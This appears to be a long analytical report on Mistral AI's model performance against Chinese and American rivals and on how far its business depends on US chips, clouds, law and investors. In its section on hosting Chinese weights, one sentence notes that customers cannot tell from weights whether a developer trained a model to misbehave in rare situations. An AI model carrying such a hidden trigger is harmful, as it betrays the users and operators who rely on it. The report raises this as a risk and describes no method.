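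Large 4 has since improved Mistral's position, but Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is still ahead of it, and MiniMax's M3.1-Flash, at 318 on the Progress Index, is roughly level with it. Sales of Chinese models have grown quickly in 2026, so Mistral may no longer earn more than these companies. The April ranking is the better test of whether lower revenue has meant weaker models, because it came only months after the accounts.

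Moonshot, which made Kimi K3.1 Pro, is privately held and publishes no accounts. In October its model scored above GPT-6 Astra on the older Intelligence Index, though OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year. On the new index, Kimi K3.1 Pro trails the best closed models by 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), but that gap is still much smaller than Large 4's.

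Z.ai and MiniMax could do this because investors funded most of their research. Z.ai spent about eight times its revenue on research, and MiniMax more than three times. But Z.ai and MiniMax each raised roughly $600 million when they listed, while Mistral had raised €1.7 billion four months earlier. So neither sales nor fundraising explains why Mistral fell behind them.

### Other explanations for the Chinese lead

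Some of China's best open models come from companies with plenty of money from other businesses. Alibaba and Tencent are internet giants, Xiaomi makes phones and cars, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. Their AI revenue is therefore a poor guide to what they can spend. Mistral has no parent company, so Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot are more useful comparisons.

Chinese developers may also have learned from American models through *distillation*, which means training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers. This costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with these companies and favours limits on chip exports to China, so it has reasons to stress the problem. If the accusation is right,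 the three companies benefited from research that Anthropic paid for. A European company that sells to banks and governments would take a larger legal and commercial risk by doing the same, and Mistral advertises the "clear lineage" of Large 4.

Distillation can't fully explain the Chinese models' performance, since imitation alone would not produce a model that beats GPT-6 Astra at terminal tasks. Access to chips doesn't obviously favour the Chinese companies either. American export rules restrict what they can buy, and the US government put Z.ai on its trade blacklist in January 2025, but they can rent chips abroad and use Chinese ones. They rarely disclose how much compute they have. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion for each token. Both figures are roughly two to three times those of Large 4, which suggests that Moonshot had more compute for training than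 Mistral.

The three-month gap may also understate the American lead. Raschka noted that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. His method dates a closed model from its release, so it doesn't count the time a company spends testing the model or holding it back.

Large revenue seems to matter for staying in first place. Besides Anthropic and OpenAI, the leaders include Google, whose parent company takes in hundreds of billions of dollars a year from advertising and other services. No company with Mistral's resources has a model as good as their best. But Anthropic had one of the world's best models at the end of 2024, when its sales were no larger than those Mistral hopes for this December. This is harder to do now because the leaders' research budgets have grown so much.

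### The rest of Europe

No other European company has a general-purpose language model as good as Large 4. Most of the successful ones have specialised. In Germany, Black Forest Labs makes image models and DeepL sells translation. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with public weights and training data, in 2025, but they built it for openness and research rather than to compete with the most advanced models. In Paris, AMI Labs, founded by Meta's former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, raised about $1 billion in March 2026 with no product to sell. It is taking a different approach, developing models that learn how the physical world behaves. European investors and their foreign partners will evidently fund research before there is revenue, though not yet on the American scale.

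Google DeepMind is the main reason not to blame a shortage of European talent. It was founded in London in 2010, still has its headquarters there, and leads the development of Gemini. It lost a great deal of money for years, and could keep going because Google had bought it in 2014. In 2019 its British company lost £477 million, and Google's parent wrote off a £1.1 billion loan to it. Europe therefore has a developer at the frontier only if one goes by where the researchers work rather than who owns the company. A government worried about access would care more about ownership, because the owner, based in California, ultimately decides what to sell and to whom.

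Compute is Europe's clearer weakness. In a catalogue of AI supercomputers that Epoch AI published in 2025, the United States had about 75% of the total computing performance, China about 15%, and the European Union roughly 5%. The catalogue covered only a fraction of the world's machines, so the percentages are approximate, but only enormous errors in coverage could put Europe near the top. The catalogue also groups machines by location, so an American cloud company's data centre in Ireland counts as European compute, and the share under European control is smaller still.

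The European Commission plans up to five AI gigafactories, data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. It announced a €20 billion fund for them in February 2025, and by June it had received 76 expressions of interest covering 60 sites in 16 countries. EU governments approved the legal basis in January 2026. The gigafactories could not have contributed to any of the models compared here, because choosing sites, arranging private finance and building all come after that approval.

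The budget also looks small for the plan. At the roughly $60,000 per chip implied by Mistral's March loan, the 100,000 chips for one gigafactory would cost $6 billion, and the chips for five would cost $30 billion. The budget is €20 billion (about $24 billion), which must also cover buildings and power supply. The Commission could build fewer gigafactories or attract more private money.

A single gigafactory would still have 26 times as many chips as Mistral used to train Large 4. The JUPITER supercomputer in Germany, with about 24,000 somewhat older Nvidia chips, is the one public machine in Europe that is already much larger than Mistral's training cluster. But scientists in many fields share it, and a developer needs thousands of chips for months at a time. How the gigafactories allocate their capacity will therefore matter as much as how many chips they have. If they divide it among hundreds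 of small projects, they will help European companies use AI but won't produce a frontier model.

### A lost race or a different market

Mistral's position can be read in two ways. The first is that it has lost the model race and now presents the loss as a strategy. Large 4 is behind American closed models by half a year or more and behind several Chinese open ones. Mistral said in October that Large 4 significantly outperformed every open-weight model from the US or Europe, but by early December it was five points behind Inkling 2 Small, an open-weight model from the American start-up Thinking Machines, and Amazon had released another open-weight model, Ergo. Mistral also hosts a Chinese developer's model for its customers, which it would have less reason to do if its own were better.

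The second reading is that Mistral has chosen customers who do not need the best model. A bank searching its own contracts needs a model that is good enough, runs where the bank wants it and will still be available next year. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reported that Mistral was pitching Large 4 to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI. The cybersecurity result supports this reading, because a model's higher general score does not help a security team if the model refuses to reproduce a flaw.

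Mistral also competes on price. It charges $2.10 per million output tokens for Large 4, Maier reported, while Moonshot charges $10 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and Anthropic about $20 for Claude Opus 5.5. A task can still cost as much or more with a weaker model, because it may write more tokens or need several attempts. LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) called running costs the preview's biggest flaw. The released version is more efficient, taking an average of 15 minutes per task in the Intelligence Index, down from 25.

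The second reading is convincing for work such as document search, translation and customer service, where models have been good enough for some time. It is less convincing for agents that work alone for hours, which is where Anthropic's sales have grown fastest. A model that completes 41% of difficult terminal tasks leaves a person to finish or redo the other 59%, while the best models leave about 34%. Customers will pay a lot to avoid that extra work, and having control over the weights does not reduce it.

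Better open-weight models are available from China and now the United States, so Mistral must rely on customers who distrust Chinese models or prefer a European supplier. Such customers exist, and Mistral may not need many of them to reach a billion dollars in sales. But they will tolerate only a limited gap in quality, so Mistral has to stay close to the frontier even if it has stopped trying to lead. Chinese developers have done this on modest revenue. Mistral has more money than Z.ai or MiniMax had when they overtook it, so its next large model will be a fairer test than Large 4 of whether lack of money held it back.

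## Which parts of Mistral's business depend on US companies

A customer that runs downloaded Mistral models on its own machines could keep using them even if every American supplier withdrew. Mistral itself could keep operating for some years, but it could not expand, because it has no substitute for Nvidia's chips. Using Mistral's models therefore does not make Europe independent of US companies.

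### Two kinds of independence

Mistral AI defines sovereignty as a customer's control over its own data, models, compute and working systems. A bank can be sovereign by this definition while using American chips, provided it owns them. Europe would also need its own sources of chips, cloud services and capital to do without American suppliers.

In February, Mensch called Mistral's products fully independent of American companies. In May, he testified under oath to a French parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence that Europe could "obviously not" compete in AI without relying on non-European companies (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). He was speaking about Europe rather than Mistral's products, but those products run on Nvidia chips, so his testimony is a better guide to both than his February statement.

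Mensch told the inquiry that Europe should seek leverage instead of isolation, by making some of its own digital services and exporting a few. If it imports them all, it has nothing to bargain with. He said Mistral earned about 75% of its revenue in Europe, including 30% in France. If Mistral reached €1 billion in annual revenue, the other quarter would be about €250 million, which is too little to influence American policy. ASML gives Europe much more leverage, because no one can make Nvidia's most advanced chips without its machines. But the Dutch government controls their export, and withholding the machines would also cut off the chips that Europe needs.

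### Chips and the software that runs on them

Nvidia has little reason to stop selling chips to Mistral, which it partly owns, but the US government could order it to stop. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world, including 17 of the 27 EU countries. France and Sweden, where Mistral has its data centres, were exempt. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply, but the government still has the legal power to restrict chip exports.

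An export ban would immediately stop Mistral's expansion to 200 megawatts by the end of 2027 and to a gigawatt by 2030, but Mistral could keep running the chips it already has. Mensch spreads the cost of a data centre over five years, which is a reasonable guide to how long its chips are worth running, so Mistral could serve customers for several years with a shrinking stock of chips. Its new models would fall behind sooner, because competitors would be training theirs on more and newer chips.

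The closest alternatives to Nvidia's chips come from AMD and Google, which are also American. China's Huawei makes them too, but the US Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's chips anywhere could break American export rules. European start-ups such as Axelera AI in the Netherlands design chips for running models, but none sells a chip on which Mistral could train a successor to Large 4. Samsung, Mistral's new shareholder, makes memory and manufactures processors that other companies design. It could help produce a replacement for Nvidia's chips, but someone would have to design it first, which takes years. Cafetech suggested in *Les nouvelles ambitions de Mistral* that Nvidia might only supply the chips for Mistral's compute business, but Mistral cannot replace those chips.

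Software is easier to keep. Nvidia says that Mistral Large 3, the predecessor of Large 4, relies on its Dynamo system, which spreads a model's work over many chips. But the open-source programs vLLM and SGLang can also run the model, and European engineers could maintain them without American help. CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its chips, is proprietary. Installed copies would keep working but would stop getting updates and security fixes. Because so much AI code depends on CUDA, moving to another company's chips would take months of reprogramming.

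### Data centres and Microsoft's purchase

Mistral's data centres are the most European part of its business. VentureBeat reported that it planned a 10-megawatt site at Les Ulis, south of Paris, in addition to its sites at Bruyères-le-Châtel, also south of Paris, and in Sweden. Mistral says Les Ulis will reduce supply risks by giving it direct control over capacity. Mensch told the inquiry that Mistral installs and connects the servers itself but needs partners for the buildings, transformers and cooling. If a landlord ended a lease, moving thousands of chips might take a year or more, but Mistral could find another site in Europe, and European courts would handle the dispute.

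Mensch was more worried about electricity. He said France has an average surplus of nearly 9 gigawatts, and he expected the companies with the most capital to take it within two years. He was asking for public-sector orders at the time, so he had reason to stress the urgency. Still, Mistral already shares sites with much richer companies. It has a very small stake in Campus IA, a data-centre project near Paris whose backers include the Abu Dhabi fund MGX. Mensch said part of the site would supply Mistral and part the large cloud companies.

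Capacity that Mistral owns can also end up serving American companies. In June, the French government's advisory council on AI, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, warned in *Dependance Day ?* (2026) that new data centres in France would not make the country more independent if most of their capacity went to American giants. Microsoft's purchase from Mistral came a month later.

If Microsoft stopped paying, Mistral would immediately lose the income and still owe its banks, but it would keep the chips and could rent them to someone else. Other customers, including ASML and the French public investor Caisse des Dépôts, have committed to Mistral's European Compute Units. Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) describes the units as multi-year rights to capacity but gives no amounts, so it is unclear how much of Microsoft's share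 these customers could take over, or at what price.

### Cloud distribution and American law

Microsoft has offered Mistral's models through Azure since 2024. Most of Mistral's customers run its models in their own data centres and cloud environments, and US companies probably provide many of those cloud environments. Three US companies hold about 70% of the European cloud market, according to a French MP's written question published by the Assemblée nationale. If a cloud provider closes a customer's account, the customer loses access to everything in it, including any Mistral model.

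If Mistral lost access to the American clouds, its sales would fall within weeks. It could send customers to its own data centres, to European hosts such as OVHcloud and Scaleway, or to their own machines. Many customers would need months to move, because their data and other software are in the American cloud they already use.

The July agreement between Microsoft and Mistral (2026) lets customers run Mistral's models on Azure Local, Microsoft software for machines on their own premises, with no outside connection. Nobody can switch off a disconnected machine remotely, but the customer still depends on Microsoft for updates.

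Belfiore (2026) argued in *Non, la "souveraineté" vendue par Microsoft et Mistral n'est pas reconnue* that the agreement the companies call sovereign does not meet the word's precise legal meaning in France. SecNumCloud, the standard for trusted clouds from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, requires protection from non-European law as well as technical security.

Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a warrant or similar order can make a provider under US jurisdiction hand over data it controls, even if the data is in Paris or Frankfurt. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux of Microsoft France told a French Senate inquiry, under oath, that he could not guarantee Microsoft would never hand over French public data this way without French approval, though he said it had never happened. Customers can protect stored files by encrypting them and keeping the keys, but this helps less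 with AI because a model normally has to read unencrypted text.

Audrey Herblin-Stoop, Mistral's public affairs director, told the May inquiry that a sovereign cloud should be free of foreign control and keep its data out of reach of American courts. Mistral offers models on Azure's public cloud, which does not meet that standard.

Mistral's own hosting comes closer to being independent of US companies. Customers can choose to have their requests processed in Europe or the United States, but even if they choose Europe, Mistral allows "limited, safeguarded transfers" to subcontractors outside the region. Customers with strict data rules would need to check who those subcontractors are and what they receive. Mistral also does business in the United States, so American courts may claim some jurisdiction over it directly.

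### Model weights, including Chinese ones

No one can remotely withdraw model weights that a customer has already downloaded. Mistral publishes its weights on Hugging Face, an American website, and the US government could block new downloads there. But anyone with a copy could put it on a European server within hours. Customers could still lose access to future models if Mistral failed or stopped publishing its weights.

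Since August 2026 Mistral has also hosted GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Mistral AI's *Z.ai GLM 5.2* (2026) says that Mistral serves the model unmodified, and it directs new users to the model's successor, GLM-5.3. Le Recul's *Mistral héberge désormais un modèle chinois* reports that Timothée Lacroix, Mistral's co-founder and technology chief, called GLM-5.2 an excellent open-weight model that everyone loved and saw no good reason to leave it out.

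Using GLM-5.2 doesn't reduce a customer's control. Requests go to Mistral's servers, not to Z.ai, and SemiAnalysis noted that the model's licence has "no regional limits". Z.ai can't take back the published version, but it could stop publishing new ones, so if Europe relied on Chinese weights, it would be replacing one foreign supplier with another. Customers also can't reliably tell from the weights whether a developer has trained a model to misbehave in rare situations.

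The US blacklisting of Z.ai restricts exports to the company but does not forbid Europeans from using its models, though that could change. Le Recul reported that four days after Mistral announced its hosting of the models, the US government said it would ask its partners to choose sides.

Le Recul also pointed out that Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, used almost the same architecture as DeepSeek's V3, with the same number of layers but half as many experts, each twice as large. Mistral seems to have trained the model from scratch, because the model has its own system for dividing text into tokens. Sharing an architecture is a much weaker dependence than hosting GLM, since DeepSeek cannot withdraw a design it has already published.

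### Shareholders

Mensch told the inquiry in May that American venture capital funds held less than 30% of Mistral. He said he would gladly have taken European ones, but there weren't any. European investors provided half the money in the September round. They now hold two thirds of the shares and three quarters of the board votes, according to Journal du Net's *Mistral lève trois milliards d'euros et se valorise 21,3 milliards d'euros* (2026). The MP's written question described Mistral's main investors as non-European, which is hard to reconcile with these figures or with the stake of about 11% that ASML bought in 2025.

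American funds that own Mistral shares cannot demand their money back, but they could refuse to invest again. That would hurt Mistral when it next needed cash, probably within a few years given its data-centre plans. The Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Commission launched, and public investors such as Bpifrance could replace some of that money. American funds could also press for a sale, but they lack the board votes to force one, and the French government can block a non-European takeover of an AI company. Mensch said that Mistral turns down buyers and intends to list its shares eventually. After a listing, Mistral would have less say over who owns its shares.

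The SecNumCloud standard limits non-European shareholders to 24% each and 39% together. Non-European shareholders own about a third of Mistral, which is below the combined limit. In September, new investors bought a seventh of the company, and non-Europeans put in half of the money. Another round like that would raise the non-European share to about 36%. Nvidia is one of these shareholders, but it has far more power over Mistral as a supplier.

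### A bank that loses its American suppliers

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended access for every customer to be sure of complying. A client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls. The department lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

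The Conseil de l'IA et du numérique saw the order as proof that the American "kill switch" was real. It also cited Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court who lost access to American digital services after the United States sanctioned him. It added that hosting an American service in France would not prevent a cut-off. But the June order did limited damage because it did not cover older models, and few customers can have depended on Fable 5, which Anthropic had released only three days earlier. The council thought a large and lasting cut-off of ordinary services such as office software was unlikely.

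Suppose a stricter order bans American companies from supplying AI models, chips, software or cloud services to Europe. A European bank uses AI to search contracts and help its programmers, either by running Mistral Large 4 on its own Nvidia servers or by using Claude through an American cloud company's data centre in Frankfurt.

| After the order | Mistral weights on the bank's servers | Claude through an American cloud |
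|---|---|---|
| Stops at once | Deliveries of new chips, Nvidia's support and updates | The model, and everything else in the cloud account |
| Decays over months or years | Software security, the number of working chips, the model's quality compared with newer ones | – |
| Continues | The model and the bank's adaptations of it | Documents, instructions and test results that the bank has copied elsewhere |

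The bank with its own servers has time to adjust. If it has 16 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 1,280 gigabytes in total, it can lose two and still fit Large 4, which needs about 1,050 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. It could then compress the model to half a byte per parameter, with some loss of quality, and run it on as few as seven chips. These figures leave out the memory needed for each request, so a careful bank would buy spares. Unpatched software could become a problem within months, although keeping the servers off the internet would reduce the risk.

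The bank that uses Claude would have to start again with another model. It could download an open-weight one, but it would also need chips to run it, and many other companies would be looking for chips at the same time. Instructions written for Claude may work badly with another model, so the bank would have to test everything again. The switch would be much faster if the bank had prepared a fallback, even if it had kept using Claude every day.

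A bank that runs Mistral through Azure's public cloud would be no better protected from a US cutoff than one that uses Claude. Mistral's own hosted service would probably continue as long as Mistral's chips lasted. A bank that runs Mistral on its own servers may still depend on American email, office software and card networks, and in that case keeping the model running would solve only a small part of its problems.

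The bank is more likely to face a milder form of dependence, in which a provider changes a hosted model without the customer's agreement. When Fable 5 returned in July, for example, Anthropic had tightened its restrictions and sent some requests to an older, weaker model, and users complained that Fable 5 had become worse at coding. Downloaded weights, by contrast, stay the same until the customer replaces them.

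### Whether Mistral is too small to matter

Some critics think Mistral is too small to deliver the independence it promises. *Qu'est-il advenu de la startup française Mistral AI ?* said Mistral had moved from competing with OpenAI to specialising in sovereignty as it lost ground to richer rivals. Atlantico's *Mistral peut-il sauver l'Europe de son retard sur l'IA ?* (2026) called a French government plan to invest €655 million in AI paltry beside the hundreds of billions Americans were spending, and said Mistral alone embodied the hopes and limits of European digital sovereignty.

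The argument is that independence requires models that can compete with American ones, that competitive models require scale, and that Mistral lacks scale. If all three premises are true, Mistral's customers must choose between independence and good AI, and most will choose good AI.

Whether a model has to be competitive depends on the work. A good model is enough for the bank's contract search, but cybersecurity defenders need models that can find flaws before attackers with the best models do. Mensch told the inquiry that letting Mythos scan the French army's code was unthinkable, and that Mistral's models could find every vulnerability publicly credited to Mythos. He offered no test results, and a flaw is easier to find once someone has shown that it exists. The Conseil de l'IA et du numérique gave cybersecurity as a reason for Europe to develop its own frontier models instead of only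 building products on foreign ones.

The second premise is weaker, since Chinese developers have built better models than Mistral's with less revenue. They still needed investors' money and a lot of compute, so a developer needs some scale, but not as much as OpenAI has. Mensch has also argued that Mistral can catch up, saying a week before Large 4 appeared that the company could narrow the gap with American models "very significantly", according to *Le grand coup de Mistral* (Rakt, 2026). *Mistral relance la France dans la course à l'IA* (Lellouche, 2026) called the launch a comeback after months in which critics had said Mistral had been left behind. *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial* (Saillofest, 2026) ranked France third in the world for its models, but Large 4's later test scores put it a long way behind models from the first two countries.

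Mistral certainly lacks scale by American standards. Mensch told the inquiry that even his goal of a gigawatt by 2029 was not enough.

The best reply to the critics is that Europe needs Mistral as a fallback, which is a smaller job than matching OpenAI. A fallback supplier has to cover essential needs, work when required and stay solvent, but it does not have to be the largest. French Tech Journal took a similar view, dismissing the pessimism about Mistral as "Euro Doomer Porn" and arguing that the frontier was not all that mattered.

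Mistral's models are already adequate for much office work, but the company still depends on investors to stay solvent. Mensch said it was spending €1 billion on research and development in 2026, nearly twice the roughly €530 million in revenue it would book if its run rate grew steadily to $1 billion. Some of that spending may overlap with the money he had budgeted for chips. The €3 billion raised in September would cover a shortfall of about €500 million a year for six years, but the planned data centres will use up much of it sooner.

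Critics have a stronger case when they question whether Mistral has enough capacity to serve as a fallback. Its two French sites would have about 50 megawatts combined, some of which Microsoft may use. OpenAI had about 1,900 megawatts at the end of 2025. If only a tenth of that served Europeans, replacing it would take nearly four times the capacity of both sites. Mistral could host the most essential users in an emergency, but everyone else would need their own chips. Downloadable weights are therefore a more valuable safeguard than Mistral's own cloud, and Europe's resilience depends partly on how many chips its companies and governments buy before any cut-off.

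A company can buy from Anthropic and keep Mistral's free weights as a backup without paying Mistral. Mensch wants governments to provide more of the demand. He estimated that public customers accounted for about 20% of Mistral's software revenue, half of it from France, and said that France's central government had not yet adopted Mistral's models on the scale that Luxembourg had.
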